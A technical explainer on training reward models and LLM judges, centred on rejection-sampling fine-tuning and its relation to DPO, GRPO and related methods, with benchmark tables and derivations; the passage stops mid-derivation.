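# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a baseline for training reward models and judges

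## Reward models, judges and how they are trained

A reward model is a model whose output is used as a score for an answer or a preference between answers. The answers usually come from a large language model, and the reward model's output substitutes for human judgments, which would cost too much to collect by the million. Reward models are mainly used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers (best-of-N selection). *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds two more uses: selecting training data and grading the output of other models.

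Many recent reward models are language models that write out an assessment before they decide. They are awkward to train because the available data include decisions but not the assessments behind them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a simple way to work around this problem, and researchers often have to show that newer training methods outperform it.

### Scalar reward models

The older kind of reward model returns one number per answer. Its builder takes a language model, adds a linear layer on top of the last internal representation so that the model outputs a number instead of a next word, and trains it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that an annotator preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. The usual training objective rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes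 that every answer has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference in quality:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

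Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the recorded outcome is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the scores would be nearly three times as strong. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probability and loss unchanged, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

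### Judges

A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that writes an assessment of one or more answers and ends with a verdict. The full text, including the reasoning and the verdict, is called a judgment trace. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges by how many answers they read at once. A pointwise judge scores one answer, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks or selects from a longer list.

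*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical pairwise case in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", while answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge first writes that A lacks detail, then that the user asked for two species and B lists three, and ends with the verdict "A".

To use such a judge as a reward model, a developer has to turn its text into a number. A pointwise judge gives one directly. With a pairwise judge, the developer can take the probability the model assigns to the letter "A" in the verdict position, or sample many traces and count how many end in "A".

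According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge's reasoning takes orders of magnitude more computation than a scalar model's single output. In the paper's comparison of open models, judges did better on hard items and scalar models did better on easy ones, so neither kind has replaced the other.

### Labels without reasoning

The label of a training item is the verdict recorded as correct. It may come from a person who preferred one answer, from how the item was built (for example, by planting an error in one of the two answers), or from a program that runs code against unit tests. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the standard preference dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. A scalar reward model needs only these triples for training.

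Language models are ordinarily taught to write something by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains them to imitate a target text. Given a prompt and a target, the algorithm raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a judge, the prompt would be the question with its two answers, and the target would be a good judgment trace. The preference triple contains only the final verdict of that trace. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, split a sound evaluation into choosing the criteria, comparing the answers on each criterion and combining the results, and point out that the preference label supervises only the final step. People can write the missing reasoning by hand, but Li and colleagues note that such data stay limited in scale and coverage.

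One could also train the model on verdicts alone, but some evidence suggests that reasoning helps. Mahan and colleagues had an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model judge pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. It agreed with the labels on 52.25% of pairs when it gave only a verdict and on 67.75% when it reasoned first. The second figure also benefits from a vote over many sampled judgments, so reasoning may not account for the whole increase.

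### Ways of training a judge from labels

Label-only fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the verdict alone. The model becomes a classifier that outputs its label as text, and it needs only one step of computation per judgment. It is not trained to reason about the answers.

RFT lets a model write the missing texts itself: the trainer samples several judgment traces for each item, keeps those whose verdict equals the label, and runs SFT on them. Mahan and colleagues call their version STaR-SFT, after the Self-Taught Reasoner, an earlier method for training models on their own reasoning. (The abbreviation RFT also circulates for "reinforced fine-tuning", which is something else.)

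Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of the failed traces too. It trains on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the dispreferred one, and it needs no separate reward model. In the judging case both texts are traces for the same item $q$: $t_w$ ends in the right verdict and $t_l$ in the wrong one. With $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy from before training, the loss is

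$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(t_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that the score $r$ is now the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a trace, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that the trainer chooses.

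Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online reinforcement learning method, so the model generates new samples as it trains. The model writes a group of traces for each item, and a rule assigns each trace a reward. Wu and colleagues give a well-formed trace 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and give a malformed trace −1. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight well-formed traces are right, each right trace gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and the update makes the right traces more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. When all eight traces earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the item provides no reward signal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore ran GRPO only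 on comparisons that their model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

### How judges are measured

The basic measure is accuracy on labelled pairs, where random guessing scores 50%. In *RewardBench*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, a scalar model is correct on a pair if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. A judge is correct if its verdict matches the label.

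A judge that samples its text can reach different verdicts on the same item, so its score can be based on a majority vote over several judgments. Mahan and colleagues used 32 per item. Whether voting helps depends on how often a single judgment is right. If each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the rest, a vote of five is right 84% of the time. At 0.4 the vote is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes errors more frequent on items that the judge usually gets wrong. Voting also takes many times more computation than a single judgment, so a table that lists both kinds of score in one column should note the difference.

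Pairwise judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The standard check, which Li and colleagues describe, is to run the judge twice with the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. A stricter score gives credit only when the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50% on a benchmark with shuffled positions but 0% under the stricter rule, while guessing at random in each order scores 25% under that rule.

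### RewardBench and its successors

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The pairs include working code against buggy code, refusals against harmful compliance, and adversarial cases where the worse answer looks attractive.

RewardBench is now close to saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the observed ceiling. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the three best scalar models score 95.1, 95.0 and 94.3. With about 3,000 items, chance alone moves a score of that size by about 0.8 points either way, so the order of those three means little. Some coding subsets are even closer to the ceiling. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for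 LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a plain GPT-4o baseline exceeds 97% on a group of them, which leaves at most five items to gain in each. Smaller judges still have room to improve. The trained judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters that Chen, Zhao and colleagues compare score from 78 to 87, so RewardBench is still useful for comparing models of that size.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally right. Outside the ties domain, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The leading model scored lowest on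 precise instruction following (for instance, "Answer without the letter u"), at 66.3%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style distorts reward models' judgments. GPT-4o wrote most of the good and bad answers, so that a reward model could not succeed just by recognising the stronger author. Many of the errors are small. In one example, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer describes it as an illustration of entanglement. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. Each answer comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), and the benchmark compares every style of good answer with every style of bad one. "Hard" accuracy is the accuracy on pairs in which the bad answer has the more elaborate style.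 In 2024 a leading model averaged 70.1% overall, and accuracy on the hard pairs was as low as 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

Those figures are now out of date. In the table below, the RewardBench column comes from Wu and colleagues and the other two come from Chen, Jiang and colleagues. The best scalar model in the table scores 92.8 on RM-Bench, so that benchmark is also approaching saturation.

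| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | – | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | judge, trained to judge | 90.9 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | judge, prompted only | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | judge, prompted only | – | 81.1 | 89.8 |
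| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | judge, prompted, with rubrics and tools | – | 85.0 | 91.5 |

The model that ranks first in the first column ranks second to last in the third. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with no special training as a judge, beats the older trained judge on both newer benchmarks. A judge's score is therefore weak evidence about its training method unless the score of the model it started from is also reported.

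High accuracy also does not guarantee a useful reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained come from different families. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a case in which training a judge helped only at first. A language model trained against the improved judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while one trained against the off-the-shelf version was at 542 after the same number of steps. In a separate experiment with checkpoints of one judge, the most accurate checkpoint was not the best to train against.

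## The procedure: sample, select, fine-tune

Researchers developed RFT mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right. It works on any task for which there is a set of prompts, a model that sometimes succeeds on them, and a way to identify the successes.

### The algorithm

One round has five steps:

1. Choose prompts for which a check exists, such as problems with known answers.
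2. Draw $N$ outputs per prompt from the sampler.
3. Run the check and discard the outputs that fail.
4. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
5. Fine-tune a model on the outputs that remain, with the likelihood loss of ordinary SFT.

The $N$ outputs differ only if the sampler picks its words with some randomness, which the trainer sets through the temperature $\gamma$. A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks that token with probability

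$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

If the model is choosing between two tokens and one has a logit 1 higher than the other, it picks that token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the top token (greedy decoding), so all $N$ outputs are identical.

With $\mathcal{K}$ for the set of kept pairs of prompt $x$ and output $y$, the fine-tuning loss is

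$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{K}}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the output tokens and excludes the prompt tokens. The loss does not include outputs that failed the check.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give a typical recipe. They worked with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose 7,473 training problems come with written solutions. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on those solutions, then used it to sample 100 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7. They dropped every solution that had a wrong final answer or in which a Python program found an arithmetic mistake. To remove near-duplicates, they kept one solution per distinct list of equations. Solutions that differ only in writing 3 +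 4 = 7 or 4 + 3 = 7 both stay, so that the model can learn that the order does not matter. They then added the surviving solutions to the original ones and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combined set.

Deduplication removed most of the data. The sampler built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. Training on every correct solution took much longer than training on the distinct ones and gave about the same accuracy, so duplicates seem to add little. Sampling also accounted for a large share of the compute, taking about 10 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.6 for fine-tuning on the original solutions.

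### The name and the abbreviation

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution $f$ that is hard to sample directly. The statistician draws $y$ from an easier distribution $g$ and accepts it with probability $f(y)/(c\,g(y))$, where the constant $c$ is large enough that this never exceeds 1. The accepted draws then follow $f$ exactly. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, explains how the term carried over: the target is the distribution of good outputs, the easier distribution is the current model, and a reward model's scores determine which outputs are accepted.

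The match is exact if the check is pass-or-fail and the trainer keeps everything that passes. The kept outputs are then draws from the model's own distribution, restricted to outputs that pass:

$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes}]}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, the probability that one sampled output passes. If the trainer removes duplicates, caps the number of outputs or keeps only the best-scoring one, the distribution changes and the term "rejection sampling" applies only loosely. RFT also trains a model on the samples, which neither statistical rejection sampling nor best-of-N selection does.

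*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the filter-and-train procedure described here "rejection fine-tuning", and DeepSeek calls it "rejective fine-tuning". The abbreviation "RFT" can also stand for reinforcement (or reinforced) fine-tuning, which usually means online reinforcement learning against a grader. A row labelled "RFT" in a results table could therefore be either the simple baseline or the more elaborate method that researchers compare with it.

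### Which outputs to keep

The simplest rule keeps every output that passes. This favours easy prompts, which yield the most passing outputs, so some trainers cap the number kept per prompt. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) drew 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and 64 on APPS, a set of programming tasks, and kept at most 10 for each problem. The strictest cap keeps one output per prompt.

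Many tasks have no pass-or-fail check, only a reward model that returns a score. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ outputs for each prompt. This rule depends only on the order of scores within a prompt, so it needs no threshold for a good score. But every prompt contributes an example, even when all $K$ outputs are bad.

A trainer can also rank the outputs for all prompts together. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four outputs each, the best scores for the individual prompts are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The five best scores overall are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the third prompt supplies two examples and the fifth supplies none. This rule assumes that scores are comparable between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

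A threshold keeps everything that scores above some value $\tau$ and makes the same assumption. Zeng and colleagues combine a threshold with an answer check:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + r_{\text{prm}}, \qquad \text{keep if } r > \tau$$

The term $r_{\text{prm}}$ is based on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It is the lowest step score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With the default of $\tau = 0$, the formula as written accepts nearly every correct answer, as well as any wrong answer whose steps all score above zero. A combined reward is therefore not automatically stricter than the answer check alone.

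Lambert suggests a control for any selection rule that relies on a reward model. The trainer fine-tunes another copy of the model on outputs picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on the selected outputs does no better than this copy, the reward model's scores add nothing.

### Pass rates and coverage

The selection rule determines how much of the training data comes from hard prompts. If a prompt has pass rate $p$, keeping every correct output yields $Np$ examples on average. All $N$ outputs fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of getting at least one correct output, called coverage, is

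$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Take three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. The table gives the expected number of training examples from each.

| Rule | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.05$ | Share from the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N=8$, keep all correct | 7.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3% |
| $N=8$, keep one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 14% |
| $N=64$, keep all correct | 57.6 | 32.0 | 3.2 | 3% |
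| $N=64$, keep at most ten | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 14% |
| $N=64$, keep one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 32% |

If the trainer keeps every passing sample, drawing more samples per prompt doesn't change the balance between easy and hard prompts. A hard prompt's share of the data is its pass rate divided by the sum of all the prompts' pass rates, because the number of samples per prompt, $N$, cancels out. With a cap on the samples kept per prompt, drawing more does improve the balance, because easy prompts have already reached the cap while hard prompts are still adding samples.

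Harder prompts require more samples to produce a correct output. To have a 95% chance of at least one, a trainer needs 59 samples at a pass rate of 0.05 and 299 at a pass rate of 0.01. A prompt that the sampler never solves contributes no training examples, however large $N$ is. Singh and colleagues sorted MATH problems by how often the base model solved them and found the largest improvements on those with pass rates between 25% and 75%. This is roughly what one would expect, since easier problems leave little room for improvement and harder ones supply few examples.

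### From STaR to ReST-EM

These methods descend directly from the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a model to reason before answering but had only questions and answers to train it on. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it write one rationale and answer for each training question, using greedy decoding. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to generate the next rationales.

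The model learned nothing from questions it got wrong, so progress eventually stopped. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization, in which the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. They then add the rationale to the training set without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 60.0% after label-only fine-tuning, 68.8% after STaR without rationalization and 72.5% with it. A fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. Singh and colleagues later tried rationalization in preliminary experiments but dropped it because it produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

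In STaR's experiments, drawing more varied samples, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, led to worse models because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both sampled at 0.7 and saw large gains. The difference may be because STaR used GPT-J, a much weaker model, and a weak model's correct answers are more often lucky. Zelikman and colleagues name binary decisions as a setting where lucky answers are especially harmful, and a pairwise judge's decisions are binary.

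In 2023, RAFT used the same loop in place of reinforcement learning in RLHF. The standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that typically holds four models in memory: the one in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model, and a critic that predicts future reward. Dong and colleagues instead sampled outputs from the current model on a batch of prompts, scored them, fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones, and repeated this with new batches until the reward stopped rising. Sampling, scoring and training happen separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. Lambert lists several well-known systems that also used the procedure, including OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. For Llama 2, Meta first ran RFT with a reward model, then applied PPO to the result.

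Yuan and colleagues measured when the procedure helps in mathematics. They also pooled the solutions of five samplers, removed duplicates and trained each model on the pool. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test set for three of their models.

| Model | SFT on original solutions | RFT on own samples | Distinct solutions per problem (own samples) | RFT on pooled samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
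| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 5.25 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 5.26 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 2.78 | 57.9 |

The largest model gained nothing from fine-tuning on its own samples. An average of 88.7 out of 100 samples per training problem were correct, but the sampler had largely memorised the original solutions and found few alternatives. The gains therefore followed the number of distinct solutions more closely than the number of correct ones.

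The 7-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 49.3%, when its pool came only from the four samplers with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Much of that pool came from larger or better-pretrained models, so the 13.4-point gain over SFT reflects some distillation from stronger teachers as well as self-training. With only its own samples, the model gained 5.8 points.

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in the same month, uses real-valued rewards. After each round of sampling, it fine-tunes several times and raises the reward threshold each time, so later passes train only on the best outputs. Singh and colleagues simplified this method into ReST-EM, which uses a pass-or-fail check. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same outputs, so one pass of fine-tuning per round is enough. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical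 method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, the reasoning) and refitting a model.

The ReST-EM experiments also provided evidence that a model's own correct outputs can be better training data than human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH questions and trained one model on a single human-written solution per question and another on a single model-written solution per question. The model trained on model-written solutions was more accurate. They hypothesize that this is because such solutions are closer to what the model would have written anyway.

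### One round or several

Yuan and colleagues ran a single round, while STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM run several. The appeal of iterating RFT is that a better sampler solves more of the hard prompts, which improves the next round's coverage. But it takes longer, because the rounds must run one after another.

Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, on MATH using either three rounds or a single round with three times as many samples per problem. Three rounds reached 41.9%, and the single round reached 40.3%. They did not repeat the runs because of the cost, and in another of their experiments 4,000 training questions did slightly worse than 2,000, so some of the 1.6-point gap may be noise. APPS has 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. A second round on APPS raised accuracy on those problems but lowered test accuracy, which points to overfitting.

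Methods also differ in which model they fine-tune each round. STaR and ReST-EM sample from the latest model but fine-tune the original one, so that errors and habits do not build up in the weights. ReST fine-tunes the latest model. Singh and colleagues tried both approaches on APPS and got similar scores, but fine-tuning the original model did much better on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

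Zeng and colleagues argue for continuing, on the grounds that restarting becomes wasteful with large datasets. Their "online RFT" uses short rounds of 500 training steps and carries over the optimiser's state and learning-rate schedule as well as the weights. They trained two models on MATH problems and tested them on MATH and GSM8K, using the combined reward from above for every method except SFT:

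| Method | Mistral-7B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: MATH | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.6 | 17.0 | 49.4 | 18.8 |
| Restart each round (ReST-EM) | 46.3 | 24.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 |
| Continue from last model | 46.6 | 24.4 | 55.3 | 27.2 |
| Online RFT | 46.8 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 27.8 |
| B-STaR | 53.8 | 27.8 | 61.6 | 29.2 |

All the variants clearly beat SFT, but the choice of starting point makes no consistent difference. The MATH test here has 500 problems, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than any gap between the three plain variants in those columns.

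Repeated rounds also tend to make outputs more alike. When Zeng and colleagues selected solutions using only the answer check, the variety of equations in the correct solutions fell steeply over nine rounds of online RFT. The final model solved 23.0% of MATH problems on the first attempt, compared with 17.0% for SFT, but only 57.2% within 32 attempts, compared with 60.8% for SFT. The second difference is small enough to be chance. By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved results at every number of attempts they tried, though their model went through far fewer rounds.

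Most iterated methods stop improving after three to five rounds, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety. Their remedy, B-STaR, resets the temperature and the threshold $\tau$ before each round. It picks the settings that maximise a "balance score" on a small sample of prompts. If a prompt has $n$ selected outputs, of which $n'$ are correct and distinct, and the trainer wants about $n^*$ per prompt, the score is

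$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

The first factor rewards having enough good examples, and the second penalises bad ones among them. With $n^* = 6$, a prompt with three good outputs among four selected scores 0.375. In B-STaR's mathematics run, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth. B-STaR beat online RFT on GSM8K by 7.0 points with Mistral-7B but by only 1.9 points with the stronger Llama model, so a carefully tuned baseline may recover much of the benefit on better models.

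### Use in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning is now the more prominent way to train reasoning models, but developers still use RFT alongside it. Lambert calls RFT one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. It can follow instruction tuning, RLHF, or reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it has no standard implementation.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a vision-language model for robots, describes a pipeline with RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage teaches the model to reason at length. Tencent's team then samples four outputs per prompt from that model and applies three filters. The answer must pass the check used in the reinforcement learning stage, a language model must judge the reasoning coherent and grounded in the image, and the team favours prompts on which the four samples agree.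 About a million examples remain. The team trains the original pretrained model on them, together with examples that have no reasoning, because the reinforcement learning model's outputs had become narrow. The team reports that one round was enough, and the resulting model is the starting point for the final stage of reinforcement learning.

The sampling budget and the agreement filter both skew the selected data towards prompts that the model already handles. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, four samples have a 19% chance of including at least one correct answer and a 1.4% chance of including two or more. A pipeline of this kind mainly consolidates what the model has already learned through reinforcement learning.

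*ReST-RL* (2025) merges the two approaches more closely. It uses rewards to select promising partial solutions and has the model write new endings for them. It then trains the model on those endings with a form of GRPO instead of having it imitate them. This did better than plain GRPO and a variant of ReST with DPO on several coding benchmarks.

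## What the training objective rewards, compared with reinforcement learning

With a pass-or-fail check, if RFT and reinforcement learning both sample outputs from the model being trained, their average first updates on any one prompt have the same direction and differ only in size. The methods diverge later because RFT usually keeps training on outputs from an older version of the model and never uses the outputs that failed.

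### The first update on one prompt

The pass rate $p$ of a prompt $x$ is a sum over all passing outputs:

$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

To raise $p$ as fast as possible, a trainer should move the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla p$. This is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nobody can list every passing text, but a rule of calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

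$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big]$$

One step of supervised fine-tuning on $y$ moves the model in the direction $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the average step on a passing output is $\nabla p / p$. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) use this identity in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* to explain why RFT is a strong baseline early in training.

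The size of the update depends on which outputs the trainer keeps. If the trainer keeps every correct output, then on average a prompt supplies $Np$ of them and each contributes $\nabla p/p$, for a total of $N\nabla p$. Since $N$ is the same for every prompt, this total is the policy gradient times a constant. It matches REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), the simplest policy-gradient algorithm.

If the trainer keeps one correct output per prompt, a prompt with pass rate $p$ contributes $\nabla p/p$ on average whenever at least one of its $N$ samples passes. The expected update is therefore $\nabla p/p$ times the coverage, $1-(1-p)^N$, which is the probability that at least one sample passes. Averaging over a prompt's correct outputs, so that each prompt counts once, gives the same expected update. Coverage approaches 1 as $N$ grows, and $\nabla p/p$ equals $\nabla \log p$, so a trainer who draws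 many samples maximises the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the average pass rate.

In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to normalise rewards are close to $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting the mean leaves the expected update unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over all outputs (their probabilities always sum to 1). Dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected update from $\nabla p$ to about $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

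Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive these results together and show that each method performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of the pass rate $p$. The function is $p$ for REINFORCE, approximately $\log p$ for rejection sampling with one vote per prompt, and approximately $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO. The table gives the resulting weights on $\nabla p$, including the values for eight samples per prompt, a common setting.

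| Method | Weight on $\nabla p$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, keep all correct | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RFT, keep one, many samples | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| RFT, keep one, $N=8$ | $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$ | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | average over possible groups | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row. With many samples, keeping one output gives the prompt at 0.1 nine times the weight of the prompt at 0.9. With eight samples, the ratio falls to about five because the prompt at 0.1 often yields no output to keep.

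GRPO concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty, and keeping one output per prompt concentrates on hard ones. The weights in the GRPO rows are largest for very hard and very easy prompts, but they multiply $\nabla p$, which is small at both extremes. Suppose $p=\sigma(z)$ for some underlying score $z$. At pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the slope $p(1-p)$ is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. The pull on $z$ is this slope times the large-sample weight. At the same three pass rates, the pull equals the slope when the trainer keeps everything, is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 when the trainer keeps one output per prompt, and is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 under GRPO.

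It is unclear how much the choice of weights matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the weighted objectives to the plain pass rate. With one prompt, all of these objectives define the same problem, and a flexible enough model would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under any of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats the log pass rate as the natural goal, because ordinary supervised learning also maximises a log-probability. Its algorithm, MaxRL, beat GRPO on every model and task in the paper and was up to 20 times more sample-efficient at test time. MaxRL also pushes down failed outputs, so its success is not evidence for RFT. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model by self-play, reports no large or consistent difference in early runs between $1/p$ weighting and GRPO's weighting, though these runs were not a controlled comparison.

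### Stale samples

RFT and reinforcement learning update the model in exactly the same direction only when the update is averaged over unlimited fresh samples and the step is vanishingly small. A round of RFT often takes hundreds or thousands of steps on one fixed set of outputs. After the first step, the model being trained differs from the one that generated those outputs. The set therefore doesn't reflect mistakes the model has picked up since sampling or include better solutions it could now find.

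Online reinforcement learning draws new samples as it goes. When it takes several steps on one batch, it usually corrects for the model's movement with the ratio

$$s_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the sample. The ratio weights each token's contribution, and clipping removes the incentive to raise it beyond a limit. If a token in a successful output had probability 0.5 at sampling time and the limit is 20%, the incentive ends once the probability reaches 0.6. Plain supervised fine-tuning has no such limit and can keep pushing the probability towards 1 for as long as training lasts.

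### What failed outputs add

In expectation, failures contain the same information as successes. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all outputs is zero, so the contribution of the passing outputs and that of the failing ones must cancel, which gives a second formula for the policy gradient:

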